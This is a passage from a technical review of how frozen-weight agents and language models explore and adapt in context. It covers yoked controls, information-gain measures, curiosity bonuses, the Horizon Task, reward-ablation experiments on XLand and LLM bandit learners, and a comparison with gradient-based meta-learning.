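An agent's tailored choices might help it by producing better data, or having control might help in itself. Psychologists separate these two effects with a yoked control, in which a second learner receives what the first one's choices produced but makes no choices. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) traces the design to animal experiments in which one dog could end a series of shocks and its partner got the same shocks without any control over them. As *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* points out, the comparison is worth running only if the self-directed learner has already beaten one that chooses at random, because otherwise there is no advantage to explain.

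Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used the design with people. A machine lit up when the right objects were on it, and participants had to find out which of four objects mattered and whether any one of them was enough or all were needed. Explorers chose their own tests. Each observer watched one explorer's tests and results. Each "proposer" suggested tests but received the results of an explorer's tests instead. When all the right objects were needed, the proportions who answered correctly were:

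| Group | Identified the objects | Identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yoked observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Observers did worse than explorers despite having the same evidence, so data quality alone did not determine how well people did. The proposers' performance is harder to interpret, because results that don't match a person's own tests can be misleading as well as outside that person's control.

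For a frozen network, the experimenter should change the design by training a second network to answer the quiz from recordings of the first network's investigations. Comparing the first network with a copy of itself would be pointless, because two networks with the same weights and the same history always give the same answer. If the second network scores as well as the first, the first network's advantage over random picks comes from the data. If it scores lower, the first network's choices may have suited its own way of processing evidence, or the second may not have trained as well.

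*Do it yourself* notes that, from a purely rational standpoint, evidence is just as informative when somebody else collects it, provided they test the learner's hypotheses or more informative ones. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) reports a small experiment consistent with this. It trained LSTMs to decide which of two causal structures had produced a sequence of ten observations. Some networks disturbed the system themselves, while others saw the disturbances and which variable each one affected. Both groups learned to solve the task, but networks that saw no disturbances could not. However, the disturbances the second group saw were random and did not come from an active partner, so this was not a yoked control.

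Dasgupta and colleagues also did not test whether a well-trained observer could have used the chosen data equally well. Their results show that chosen data led to better performance than random data.

### Experimenting after imitation alone

An agent may also learn to investigate without controlling anything during training. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer only to predict an expert's actions. In each recorded lifetime, the expert faced a new causal graph of five variables, A to E. It set each variable once, then found out which variable it had to maximise and chose the best intervention. At test time, the transformer chose the actions itself.

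In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on a path through D, yet the agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its final choices with those of several shortcuts. One shortcut, much like the look-up described above, was to repeat whichever intervention had moved the goal variable most, reversing its sign if necessary. The agent's choices matched the expert's more closely than any shortcut's. Scores fell sharply when the researchers removed the experiments from both training and test, or replaced them with plain observation.

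Algorithm distillation's control, which imitated only expert play, had failed in most environments. The difference may be that Lampinen's expert starts each lifetime by running experiments, so the recordings show how to find things out as well as what to do afterwards. Training on more graph structures also helped. The main agent trained on 1,277. Agents trained on 428 generalised less well, and those trained on 195 overfitted and did poorly on the test graphs.

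A fixed sweep is easy to copy, so Lampinen and colleagues made the experiments depend on the situation. Of ten variables, only five mattered in a given lifetime, and a cue marked those five. The agent learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even for combinations absent from training. But the cue identified which variables to investigate, and the agent could choose later experiments without using the results of earlier ones.

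The results do matter in a harder task with images. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earns reward for choosing an object that is unique in one of these properties. The property that determines reward is hidden and changes between lifetimes. In each of the first three trials, the agent can alter an object to make it stand out, choose an object and see whether that earns reward. The final trial has several objects, each unique in a different property. The expert stops experimenting once it finds the right property. The agent learned this task and also handled harder starting arrangements than any in training.

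Agents learned and generalised much more readily when they were also trained to predict short explanations, such as a statement that shape is the property that counts and that the chosen object is uniquely square. In a separate experiment, every rewarded training object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the uniquely shaped object, and the same was true for colour and texture. The agents did no investigating in this experiment, so it shows how explanations affect generalisation but not how they affect information seeking.

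Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties ever counted. The model could discover and use the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning and followed a fixed order of experiments. It copied a fixed routine more easily than a strategy that responds to results. When the player in the examples stopped experimenting after a success, the model did far worse if the new property was texture, the last in the order.

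### Measuring what an agent finds out

A quiz score depends on both finding facts and using them. The simplest way to separate the two is to give the agent the facts. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) does this with language models that must plan for a simulated human operator. In one condition the model must ask the operator for the hidden facts, and in the other it gets them all at the start. If it plans well only in the second condition, it failed to gather the facts in the first. The same method revealed the agents' problem in Alchemy.

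To measure the investigation itself, one can calculate how far each action should reduce uncertainty. With b(ξ) as the probability of task ξ, the uncertainty in bits is

H(b) = − Σ b(ξ) log₂ b(ξ),

and the expected information gain of an action is

gain = H(b) − E[ H(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief after seeing the result. In the bandit with eleven arms, one of the first ten is the good one, so H starts at log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Pulling the informative eleventh arm removes all of it. Pulling an ordinary arm removes 0.47 bits on average, because nine times in ten it rules out only one possibility.

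Samiei and colleagues use a simpler measure. If N explanations fit the evidence before a test and N′ fit it afterwards, the gain is log₂(N / N′) bits. Their task starts with 32 explanations, so a test that leaves 8 gains 2 bits. This measures the actual gain from a test, which depends partly on luck. A test that can only confirm one explanation gains 5 bits if it succeeds, but its expected gain is 0.20 bits. A test that is certain to rule out half of the explanations gains 1 bit. Expected gain is a fairer measure of an agent's choices. On the graphs of Dasgupta and colleagues, one could calculate the expected gain of every possible pick and count how often the agent chooses the best one.

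Liu and colleagues criticise earlier training methods that reward an agent for learning to predict its surroundings in general, because the agent then spends time on details that don't affect the task. Their method, DREAM, uses a label for each training task to learn which facts the task requires, and rewards exploration only for recovering those facts. The equivalent in an evaluation is to let ξ describe only the facts that could change the best action.

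Coverage, the share of rooms, objects or variables that the agent has tried, is easier to compute. It needs a random baseline, since random picks cover 68% of the visible variables in the causal graphs. It also counts every item equally, however informative. In the eleven-armed bandit, pulling four ordinary arms gives more coverage than pulling the informative arm but reveals less.

Charging for information tests whether an agent investigates only when the information is worth the price, which free investigation cannot test. Suppose that in the ten-pull game with two arms, the agent may pay to see the result of one extra pull without collecting its payout. Seeing this result raises the best policy's expected total by 0.40 before the first pull, but by only 0.08 before the second. An agent that weighs evidence correctly should therefore pay 0.20 before the first pull and refuse the same price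 before the second. An agent that pays both times is looking out of habit, since the second look is worth less than its price.

Denil and colleagues varied the penalty for delay by changing the discount, which makes late answers worth less. When the penalty was fairly high, agents trained on easy problems answered as soon as they found a heavy block. Those trained on hard problems usually made at least four pokes, enough to try every block. When the penalty was lower, a single agent tended to take longer if the two heaviest blocks were close in mass. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) penalized agents for each observation they made while balancing a pole, and the agents learned to observe only when they had to. In all these cases the penalty was fixed in training. A frozen agent can respond to a new penalty only if it receives the penalty as an input or can infer it.

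### When curiosity favours the less informative choice

Some training methods add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for experiences that seem novel or surprising. Such a reward can be a misleading measure of exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that the behaviour that maximises it can be strictly less informative than another available behaviour.

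One example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses either "Inspect" or "Play". "Inspect" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. "Play" leaves the display on, showing random digits and colours, but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. Either way, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing about the machine by watching it.

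Viteri and colleagues compare two behaviours by asking whether the record from one could stand in for the record from the other. An agent that inspected can fake the display by generating random digits and colours itself. An agent that played cannot reproduce the answer about the alarm, because a long silence fits both a late alarm and no alarm. Inspecting is therefore strictly more informative. Yet several well-known scores favour playing:

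- A count-based bonus pays more for observations the agent has rarely seen. The display keeps producing a variety of them, so over 64 steps or more, every behaviour that maximises the bonus skips inspection.
- A surprise bonus pays for observations that are hard to predict. Random digits stay hard to predict forever.
- Empowerment pays for influence over future observations. The agent's buttons affect the display only while it is on.

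Scores based on changes in belief avoid this problem, but some can rate learning less over several steps above learning more at once. Suppose there are four unknown bits, which makes 16 equally likely possibilities. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Consider a score that adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. Each single bit halves the number of possibilities and changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so the second option scores 3. The first option scores only 1.875. Information gain correctly ranks the first option higher, with 4 bits against 3.

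Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, total expected information gain always ranks a strictly more informative behaviour higher. The causal graphs of Dasgupta and colleagues meet this condition, so information gain is a sound measure for them. The alarm does not meet it, because it has infinitely many possible delays, and without discounting the total information gain is 2 bits whether or not the agent inspects. These results apply to behaviour that maximises each score exactly, which a trained agent may not do. The results also assume that all information is valuable, including facts that would never affect a reward.

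### Noise that looks like exploration

An agent that tries many different things may be seeking information, or its choices may just be noisy. Trained policies usually sample their actions from a probability distribution, so some variation remains even if it serves no purpose. Noise can also be useful, as in the pseudo-Thompson sampling that Rentschler and Roberts propose.

Psychologists separate directed from random exploration with the Horizon Task. In each game, a person makes four prescribed pulls on two slot machines and then has either one free choice or six. Information is no use to somebody with one choice left, so any difference in the first free choice between the two versions reflects the value of learning. If the person has pulled one machine once and the other three times, choosing the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain than when one does is directed exploration.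 If they have pulled each machine twice, neither choice is more informative, and more variable choices when six remain are called random exploration. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than a million trials of the task from 1,392 people.

People did both. Luo and colleagues then asked whether the extra variability hid a pattern that simple models had missed. They trained neural networks to predict people's choices. Without information about who was playing, the networks were right 81% of the time with one choice left and 73% with six. Giving the networks the player's identity narrowed the gap from 8 percentage points to 6. In the longer games, choices became easier to predict as fewer remained. The variability therefore increases with the value of exploring, even though much of it seems to be truly random.

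*CogBench* (2024) applies the Horizon Task to language models. When the model has seen both slot machines equally often, *CogBench* counts choosing the one with the lower average reward as random exploration. A model that miscalculates the averages would make the same choice, so the only evidence of exploration is how much more often the model chooses that machine with six choices left than with one.

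Experimenters can go further with a frozen network than with people, because they can read its action probabilities directly. They can hold the history fixed, change only the number of choices the agent is told remain, and check whether probability shifts towards the more informative action. If the probabilities merely become more even, the agent is adding noise. If they don't change, it isn't accounting for the future value of information. AdA might show little change on this test, because its first-trial scores hardly depended on how many trials it had left.

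Another check is to make the agent always take its most probable action. If it then gathers less information and scores lower, sampling its actions was helping it explore. The decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues explores by sampling, so it should show this drop on tasks where it has to try arms that look second best. An agent that investigates deliberately should still pick the informative arm.

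## Testing whether reward drives the change

An agent with frozen weights can look for information, use what it finds and earn more reward without responding to the rewards it receives. Its history may contain those rewards, but it also contains everything else the agent observed. Run and Ding say the context may include demonstrations, task descriptions, retrieved memories and written feedback, and their definition of in-context reinforcement learning doesn't depend on which of these it contains. Moeini and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include imitating an expert. An agent described as doing in-context reinforcement learning therefore may not be learning from reward, and an experimenter has to test separately whether it is.

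### A slot machine with a lamp

In a variant of the slot machine from the first section, whose arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, each arm has a lamp above it. After the first pull, the lamp above the good arm comes on and stays on. The machine keeps all winnings until the tenth pull and then pays them out together.

An agent trained on many such machines pulls a random arm first and then pulls the lit arm nine times, for an expected total reward of 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6. This counts as learning at test time, but the agent changes its behaviour before it receives any reward. Rewards during training led it to follow the lamp, and its choices within the lifetime don't depend on reward.

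Now suppose that the machine pays after every pull, and that on one machine in twenty the wrong lamp comes on. Reward could then play any of three roles at test time:

- The agent sees reward and shifts towards whatever paid.
- The agent sees reward but treats it as one clue among several about which task it is in.
- The agent sees no reward, or ignores it, and adapts from other observations.

On most machines all three agents soon pull the same arm, so their scores hardly differ. The agents differ when the lamp indicates one arm but the payouts favour the other. Suppose the lamp above B is on, and the experimenter makes the agent pull A, which pays out. From the lamp alone, the odds are 19 to 1 that B is the good arm. Each win on A divides those odds by nine, so they are about 2.1 to 1 in favour of B after one win and about 4.3 to 1 in favour of A after two.

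| Agent | Next pull after one win on A | Next pull after two wins on A |
|---|---|---|
| Follows payouts only | A | A |
| Weighs payouts together with the lamp | B | A |
| Ignores payouts | B | B |

A reward can even lead an agent to switch away from the action that earned it. In the eleven-armed bandit from the section on choosing tasks, the informative arm's reward indicates which other arm to pull. An agent that simply repeated rewarded actions would not make that switch.

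### An agent that never observed its reward

DeepMind's XLand agent, a forerunner of the Adaptive Agent, is a large-scale example of an agent that acts without seeing its reward. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built its goals from simple conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The reward is 1 at every step on which the goal holds and 0 otherwise, over 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent receives a camera image, the forces on any object it is holding, and the goal, but not the reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

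One part of the system did receive reward as an input during training. Stooke and colleagues found that training went faster when a separate estimate of future reward, v, also took the previous step's reward as an input. The agent's own estimate, v̂, used only its observations and its goal, and training penalised the squared difference between the two estimates, ‖v − v̂‖². The policy did not take v as an input, so the previous reward could not affect the agent's actions through v at test time.

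When a goal offers alternatives, the agent estimates the future reward for each one, and the network is built to act on the alternative with the highest estimate. In one test, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid either on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first the estimate for the floor was higher. About 2.5 seconds in, the sphere came into view, the estimate for the sphere option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. Seeing the sphere prompted this change, since the agent had not yet earned any reward.

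In the best-known example, an agent in a large open room had to put a black cube and a yellow cube each near a purple one, while keeping black and yellow apart. A line with purple in the middle solves this. The agent first brought the cubes together. At about ten seconds it looked at an arrangement in which yellow and black were too close, then went back to moving the cubes for several dozen seconds. At about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement, looked at it, and stopped.

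Stooke and colleagues use the agent's value estimates as evidence that it recognises success. In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge and formed a ramp. The agent's value estimate rose rapidly once it could see the pyramid beyond the slab. The evidence is less clear in the cube task, where Stooke and colleagues judged from the agent's value estimate and internal activity that it was "still clearly not content" even as it left the correct arrangement alone.

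They also recorded activations from 30,000 episodes and grouped similar vectors together. They could tell from the group alone whether the goal held at that moment, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore carry information about success that the network must have computed from its observations.

### Other explanations for the reshuffling

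The cube task is one of three case studies that Stooke and colleagues selected. They do not report how often the agent solved it, how often it stopped at a wrong arrangement, or any results with a part of the agent, such as its memory, removed.

The memory matters because a very simple rule would produce the same behaviour: if the goal doesn't hold, move the cubes, and if it does, stop. An agent that follows this rule learns nothing from its failures. If each reshuffle succeeds with probability p, the chance of success within k attempts is

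1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which rises with k even though the agent never improves. Suppose that the only thing that varies is which cube ends up in the middle. An agent that reshuffles at random needs three attempts on average, and one that remembers its failures and avoids repeating them needs two. An experimenter could distinguish them by counting repeated mistakes over many runs.

The agent may also have acquired the reshuffling as a habit. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first learned partly by copying the best agent from the previous one. For the first two generations, they replaced the usual reward with |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, which rewards the agent for making the goal true, then false, then true again. They did this to make the agents interact with objects, and it worked. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward, but they began by copying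 agents that had earned reward by changing things back and forth. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the experimentation could be a general fallback for situations the agent doesn't know how to solve.

The agent's ability to recognise success is also unsurprising. It receives a precise statement of the goal, and once a program has turned the picture into a list of object positions, a few lines of code can check whether the goal holds. The simulator computes the reward this way. Training also taught the agent to recognise success through an extra output that had to report which of the goal's conditions currently held. The value estimates are weak evidence too, because training fits them to future reward, so they should rise near success whether or not they cause the agent to stop.

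DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), says that the behaviours are consistent but often seem accidental, and that intentionality is difficult to pinpoint.

One failure shows how narrow the agent's experimentation was. In a hand-written task, it had to get another player onto a particular floor. That player followed the agent around, so the agent only needed to walk there. But the agent could not see the other player's goal and did not discover by trying things out that the player would follow it, so it never earned any reward. Showing it the reward would probably not have helped, because the reward would have stayed at zero until the first success. When Stooke and colleagues trained the weights on an easy version of this task for another 100 million steps, about half an hour of computing, the agent learned to lead the other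 player to the floor.

The strongest evidence that the goal guides the agent comes from an intervention. On 500 tasks with simple goals and an inactive co-player, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an extended episode, which had never happened in training. The agent then scored almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had wiped at the moment of the change. It therefore followed its current goal, with no reward signal from which to learn that the old one no longer applied. But it also gained no visible advantage from having spent a minute in the same surroundings, and it should have gained one if it had learned where things were. A similar intervention would suit the cube task. If the experimenter changes the goal just after the agent stops, and the agent starts moving the cubes again, the goal controlled the stopping.

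### Changing the rewards in a history

When an agent does observe reward, an experimenter can change the rewards and leave the rest of the history alone. The two-armed slot machine, without its lamps, shows what each change should do. Suppose the experimenter dictates six pulls, and arm A pays on three of its four while arm B pays on neither of its two. The first section's count, which subtracts the results favouring B from those favouring A, is then 4 in favour of A.

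| Change to the payouts | Count in favour of A | Best next pull, given the altered history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | A |
| Remove them | No evidence | Either |
| Set them all to 0 | −2 | B |
| Set them all to 1 | 2 | A |
| Invert them | −4 | B |
| Permute them at random | 4, 0 or −4, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | A, either or B |

Removing the reward from the agent's input tests whether the agent needs it. But if the network has always received a reward, its score could drop because the input format is unfamiliar rather than because it lost the information the reward carried.

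Holding the payouts constant preserves the format, but no constant is neutral. If all six payouts are zero, every pull has failed, so an agent that reads reward correctly should prefer the arm that has failed less often. If all six are one, it should prefer the arm that has succeeded more often. An experimenter who tries only zeros might see the agent switch to B and conclude that the agent is broken, so it is worth running both.

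Permuting the payouts keeps the number of wins the same but breaks their link with the actions. One permutation in five leaves the evidence unchanged here, so the experimenter has to average over many permutations. Permuting changes nothing if every pull had the same payout.

Swapping in the payouts from another history also breaks the link, but it keeps the payouts in their original order. This matters if the agent responds to a trend, such as rewards that rise from trial to trial. As when swapping whole histories, the other history needs to come from a task with a different correct answer. Otherwise, many of the borrowed payouts may still favor the correct answer to the current task.

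Inverting the rewards is the most demanding of these tests because the expected change is specific. An agent that shifts towards rewarded choices should now choose B. These tests all show whether reward influences an agent, but not whether the agent follows rewards or treats them as clues. Distinguishing the two requires a test where reward conflicts with other evidence, as in the lamp game.

The six-pull history is also flawed because A is both the better arm and the more frequent one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models bandit histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its rewards had been low. The 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time. The small model would probably pull A in every row of the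 table, and anyone who looked only at the unaltered history would think it had learned from the rewards. A fairer history would have equal pulls of each arm, or fewer pulls of the better one.

### Why different interventions give different answers

The agent's own actions also reveal information about its rewards. If the agent chose its pulls freely, a long run on A suggests that A was producing rewards, so some evidence about the rewards remains even after they are deleted. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, measured how badly this can mislead a researcher.

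Xie simulated players on a slot machine with four arms whose average payouts drift over 200 pulls. In one version, the players chose using only what they had learned from payouts, apart from a few random choices. Xie then trained networks to predict each player's next choice. A fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the player's actual choice a probability of 0.68 (geometric mean), and a second copy, trained without seeing any payouts, gave it 0.62. Guessing would give 0.25. Reward drove nearly everything these players did, but a researcher who saw only these probabilities might conclude that the players hardly used it.

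Next, Xie kept the networks that had trained with payouts and gave them each player's own choices with another player's payouts. The same change to the players' true decision rule shows how large the effect should be:

| Predictor | Probability of the actual choice, own payouts | Probability of the actual choice, another player's payouts |
|---|---|---|
| True decision rule | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.68 | 0.56 |
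| Small recurrent network | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Small transformer | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The networks predicted the choices almost as well as the true rule but responded far less to the swap. A simple learning model with two adjustable parameters predicted worse than all three networks, but its probabilities changed more like the true rule's. In a second task, where players searched a grid of 25 squares, the Llama model did better than the simple model on both measures. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show whether a model responds to reward as the players do.

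Retraining without rewards tests whether the remaining information is enough for the task, while swapping rewards in a fixed network tests whether that particular network responds to them. The two tests can give different results. Xie also warns that deleting rewards, replacing them with placeholders and swapping them are not interchangeable. Anyone who reports that "reward didn't matter" therefore has to specify the intervention.

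Xie's networks stood in for the players, and the recorded choices stayed the same even when the payouts changed. Someone testing a frozen agent can experiment on the agent itself, in two ways. One is to edit a recorded history and read the agent's probabilities for the next action, which isolates its response to reward. The other is to change the payouts while the agent plays. This also changes its later choices and the evidence it collects, so the test shows the full effect on behaviour but makes the cause of any single choice harder to trace.

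### Language models that do respond to reward

Some frozen language models respond to reward in their context. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters on text classification. The model labels a text and is told whether its label was correct, but not which label was correct. Its past attempts and their outcomes are then included in the context when it labels the next text.

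The models improved with experience, but almost all of their gain over a model with no examples disappeared when Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the outcomes. Inversion is the stronger test because it kept the same texts, labels and format in the context. If the models had benefited only from seeing more examples of the problem, inversion would have done little harm. The models also tolerated errors in 10% of the outcomes.

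Two details limit what we can conclude from this about reward in general. The context gave outcomes in words (correct or incorrect) rather than numbers, and including failed attempts made the results worse. A guess marked correct is equivalent to a labelled example, so the models may have been copying their successes as they would copy a teacher's answers. An agent that used reward fully would also learn from its failures which labels to avoid.

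In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) added each attempt at a problem and its numerical score to the context, with the word "Reward" before the number, and asked the model to try again. They tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With prompts that alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best answer so far, the model solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% for independent attempts without any history. Both figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so the history led the model to solutions that repeated sampling did not find.

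In this game, GPT-4.1 itself scored each step from 0 (impossible to reach 24) to 3 (certain), so it received no outside information. In another experiment, Song and colleagues avoided this by asking a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Over 200 rounds, its attempts overlapped more and more with the real abstracts, while independent sampling and a method based on written self-criticism soon levelled off. The model could not have remembered the abstracts, so the missing information had to come from the scores.

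Performance also dropped when Song and colleagues took the reward away, though their controls have the weaknesses described above. In one, they set every reward to 0, which on the Game of 24 scale marks every step as hopeless. In another, they removed the rewards but also changed the instructions, telling the model only to produce something different each time. None of their five ablations shuffled the scores among the attempts, which would have kept the instructions and the range of scores the same. In one model, 29% of the attention heads they examined (the components that select which parts of the input to read) attended more to attempts with higher scores or more to attempts with lower scores, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This shows that scores are related to what the model reads, but not how much they change its answers.

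Numerical rewards do not always work better than other feedback. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Song and colleagues compared their method with Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its own attempts and sees no reward. Qwen3-32B solved 47% of the problems with rewards and 43% with Self-Refine. When allowed to reason at length before answering, it solved 80% with rewards and 83% with Self-Refine.

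### Deploying an agent without reward

A builder might remove the reward input at deployment because nobody can measure reward there, or to try to stop the agent from adapting. How well the agent then performs depends on what else it observes. On a plain slot machine the payouts are the only evidence, so the network of Wang and colleagues fell to chance without them. The causal-graph agents in the previous section changed their answers based on what they observed in a phase without reward. The XLand agent kept pursuing its goal without reward because it had learned in training to recognise success.

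Agents can also get information about reward from sources other than the reward signal itself. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) trains and deploys transformers without any numerical reward, using labels that state which of two options is better. On new tasks, these agents did considerably better than a standard algorithm that trained from scratch on each task for 1,000 episodes. They were less effective when the labels compared whole attempts instead of single steps. Moeini and colleagues describe agents that receive a "return-to-go", the total reward still to come, which the builder has to estimate at test time. Anyone claiming that an agent adapts without reward should therefore account for preference labels, target returns, messages such as "correct" and any score visible on the screen.

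An agent that cannot see reward relies on its training to have taught it the right signs of success. Suppose an agent has learned to follow the lamp, but on a new machine the lamp lights above the bad arm. If the agent cannot see payouts, its expected total reward over ten pulls is 0.5 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.4, and it will do no better on the next machine of that kind. An agent that weighs both the lamp and the payouts usually abandons the lit arm after one or two losses.

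Removing the reward input is also a poor way to keep an agent's behaviour fixed, because the agent can still adapt to whatever else it observes. To prevent adaptation between trials, the builder has to wipe the internal state as well.

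## Comparing it with learning by gradient descent

Suppose an agent pulls arm A of the two-armed slot machine from the first section and wins on its first pull. An agent that learns by gradient descent responds by changing its weights. The simplest such agent has two weights, z_A and z_B, which are its preferences for the arms. It pulls A with probability

π(A) = exp(z_A) / ( exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) ),

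a formula known as the softmax. Both preferences start at 0, so π(A) starts at 0.5. The basic policy-gradient rule, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward r that it earned. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, write it for a batch of samples. For a single pull of A it is

z ← z + η r ∇ log π(A),

where η is the learning rate. The gradient is 0.5 for z_A and −0.5 for z_B. With η = 0.1 and r = 1, the preferences become 0.05 and −0.05, and π(A) rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. The agent would need about 50 wins in a row to reach 0.9.

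The same win raises the frozen agent's belief that A is the good arm from 0.5 to 0.9. If the agent always pulls the arm it believes is more likely to be good, it goes from choosing at random to always choosing A.

### Speed is not the defining difference

Gradient descent can be fast. With a learning rate of 2.2 instead of 0.1, the same win takes the gradient learner straight to 0.9.

The learner can also keep the small step and start from weights where a small step has a large effect. Suppose each preference is c × w, where each arm has its own weight w and both arms share the weight c. If both w's start at 0, one win at η = 0.1 creates a gap of 0.1c² between the preferences. If earlier training has set c to 4.7, one win again raises π(A) to 0.9.

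Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, searches for such starting points. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, choose the starting weights θ to minimise

Σ L_task( θ − α∇L_task(θ) ),

summed over tasks, where α is the step size and the loss L_task is the negative of the reward. The formula scores θ by how well the agent does after a gradient step, so θ itself can be a poor policy. In reinforcement learning, the procedure is:

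1. Draw a batch of tasks and play a few trials of each with the weights θ.
2. For each task separately, take a gradient step from θ to get adapted weights θ′.
3. Play new trials of each task with its own θ′.
4. Change θ so that these second scores improve.

The last step takes extra computation because it requires calculating how a change in θ would alter the result of the gradient step. On a new task, the agent repeats only the first two steps. If it takes several gradient steps, it needs new trials for each one.

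Gradient learners can also adapt within a trial. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to predict how a robot's body would move, and used the predictions to choose actions. One version took a gradient step on the most recent time steps, and another updated a recurrent hidden state. The gradient version adapted in under a second and let a small legged robot cope with a missing leg.

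Methods with frozen weights also differ from one another. PEARL uses its experience to infer a vector that describes the task, and keeps its weights fixed. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, it adapted faster than MAML and RL² on simulated movement tasks, probably because its training could reuse old data. But it always needed two exploration trials before it did well, and on the harder Meta-World tasks it solved none before the third trial.

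### What does differ

| | Frozen weights | Gradient descent on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the change | Hidden activations or context | The weights |
| Source of the update rule | Meta-training | The designer, though training may tune the starting point and step size |
| How long the change lasts | Until someone wipes the internal state or the context drops it | Until later updates overwrite it or someone restores the old weights |
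| Capacity | The size of the hidden vector or context window | The number of weights that can change, though new updates may damage old skills |
| Cost | No gradients to compute, but a longer context slows every later step | Gradients and often many attempts, but no extra context to read afterwards |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Improvement only as far as the learned rule applies | Improvement can usually continue with more data |

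Nagabandi and colleagues write both kinds of learner as θ′ = u_ψ(D, θ), where D is recent experience and u is the update rule. In their gradient version, the designer chooses gradient descent as u, and training can at most tune its step size ψ. In their recurrent version, ψ stands for the weights that update the hidden state, so training determines the rule itself.

On the slot machine, a losing pull gives a reward of 0, so REINFORCE changes nothing, although a loss on A is as informative as a win. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, here 0.5, from every reward. A learning rate of 4.4 then gives the right update for the first pull, with a win on A taking π(A) to 0.9 and a loss taking it to 0.1. But the rule is still wrong for the second pull, because a loss after the win only lowers π(A) to 0.85, whereas the frozen agent's belief correctly returns to 0.5.

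This is a difference in what each method usually learns, not a hard limit. Nagabandi and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent from a learned starting point can express the same update rules as a deep recurrent network, provided the network being updated is large enough.

A prescribed rule has an advantage when the task is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent that counts results is given a machine where A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8. It treats every win as strong evidence for the arm it pulled, because on its usual machines a bad arm rarely wins. Since A wins more often than it loses, the count can keep growing in A's favour. In 23% of lifetimes the agent settles permanently on A, the worse arm.

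REINFORCE without a baseline changes the gap between the preferences by an average of

2ηp(1 − p)(μ_A − μ_B)

per pull, where p is the probability of pulling A and μ_A and μ_B are the arms' average payouts. On average, this moves the agent towards the better arm whatever the odds are. It is slow, though. At η = 0.1, an agent that followed this average would take about 330 pulls to choose B 90% of the time.

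Researchers call a method "consistent" if, in theory, it can learn any new task given enough data. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) tested MAML, RL² and VariBAD on tasks outside their training range, from simple navigation to simulated robots. In most cases the consistent methods adapted reasonably well and the others did not, but theoretical consistency was not always enough. The study also continued to train every part of the agents by gradient descent on the new tasks. Developers can do this when a frozen agent fails on an unfamiliar task, but its weights are then no longer frozen.

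### Context and weight updates in the same agent

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two kinds of learning, separately and together, in a language-model agent. They published the study in November 2026. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and it worked through 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 bugs in one code repository;
- 21 file-management jobs in a suite of simulated apps;
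- 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory;
- 44 faulty queries for one database.

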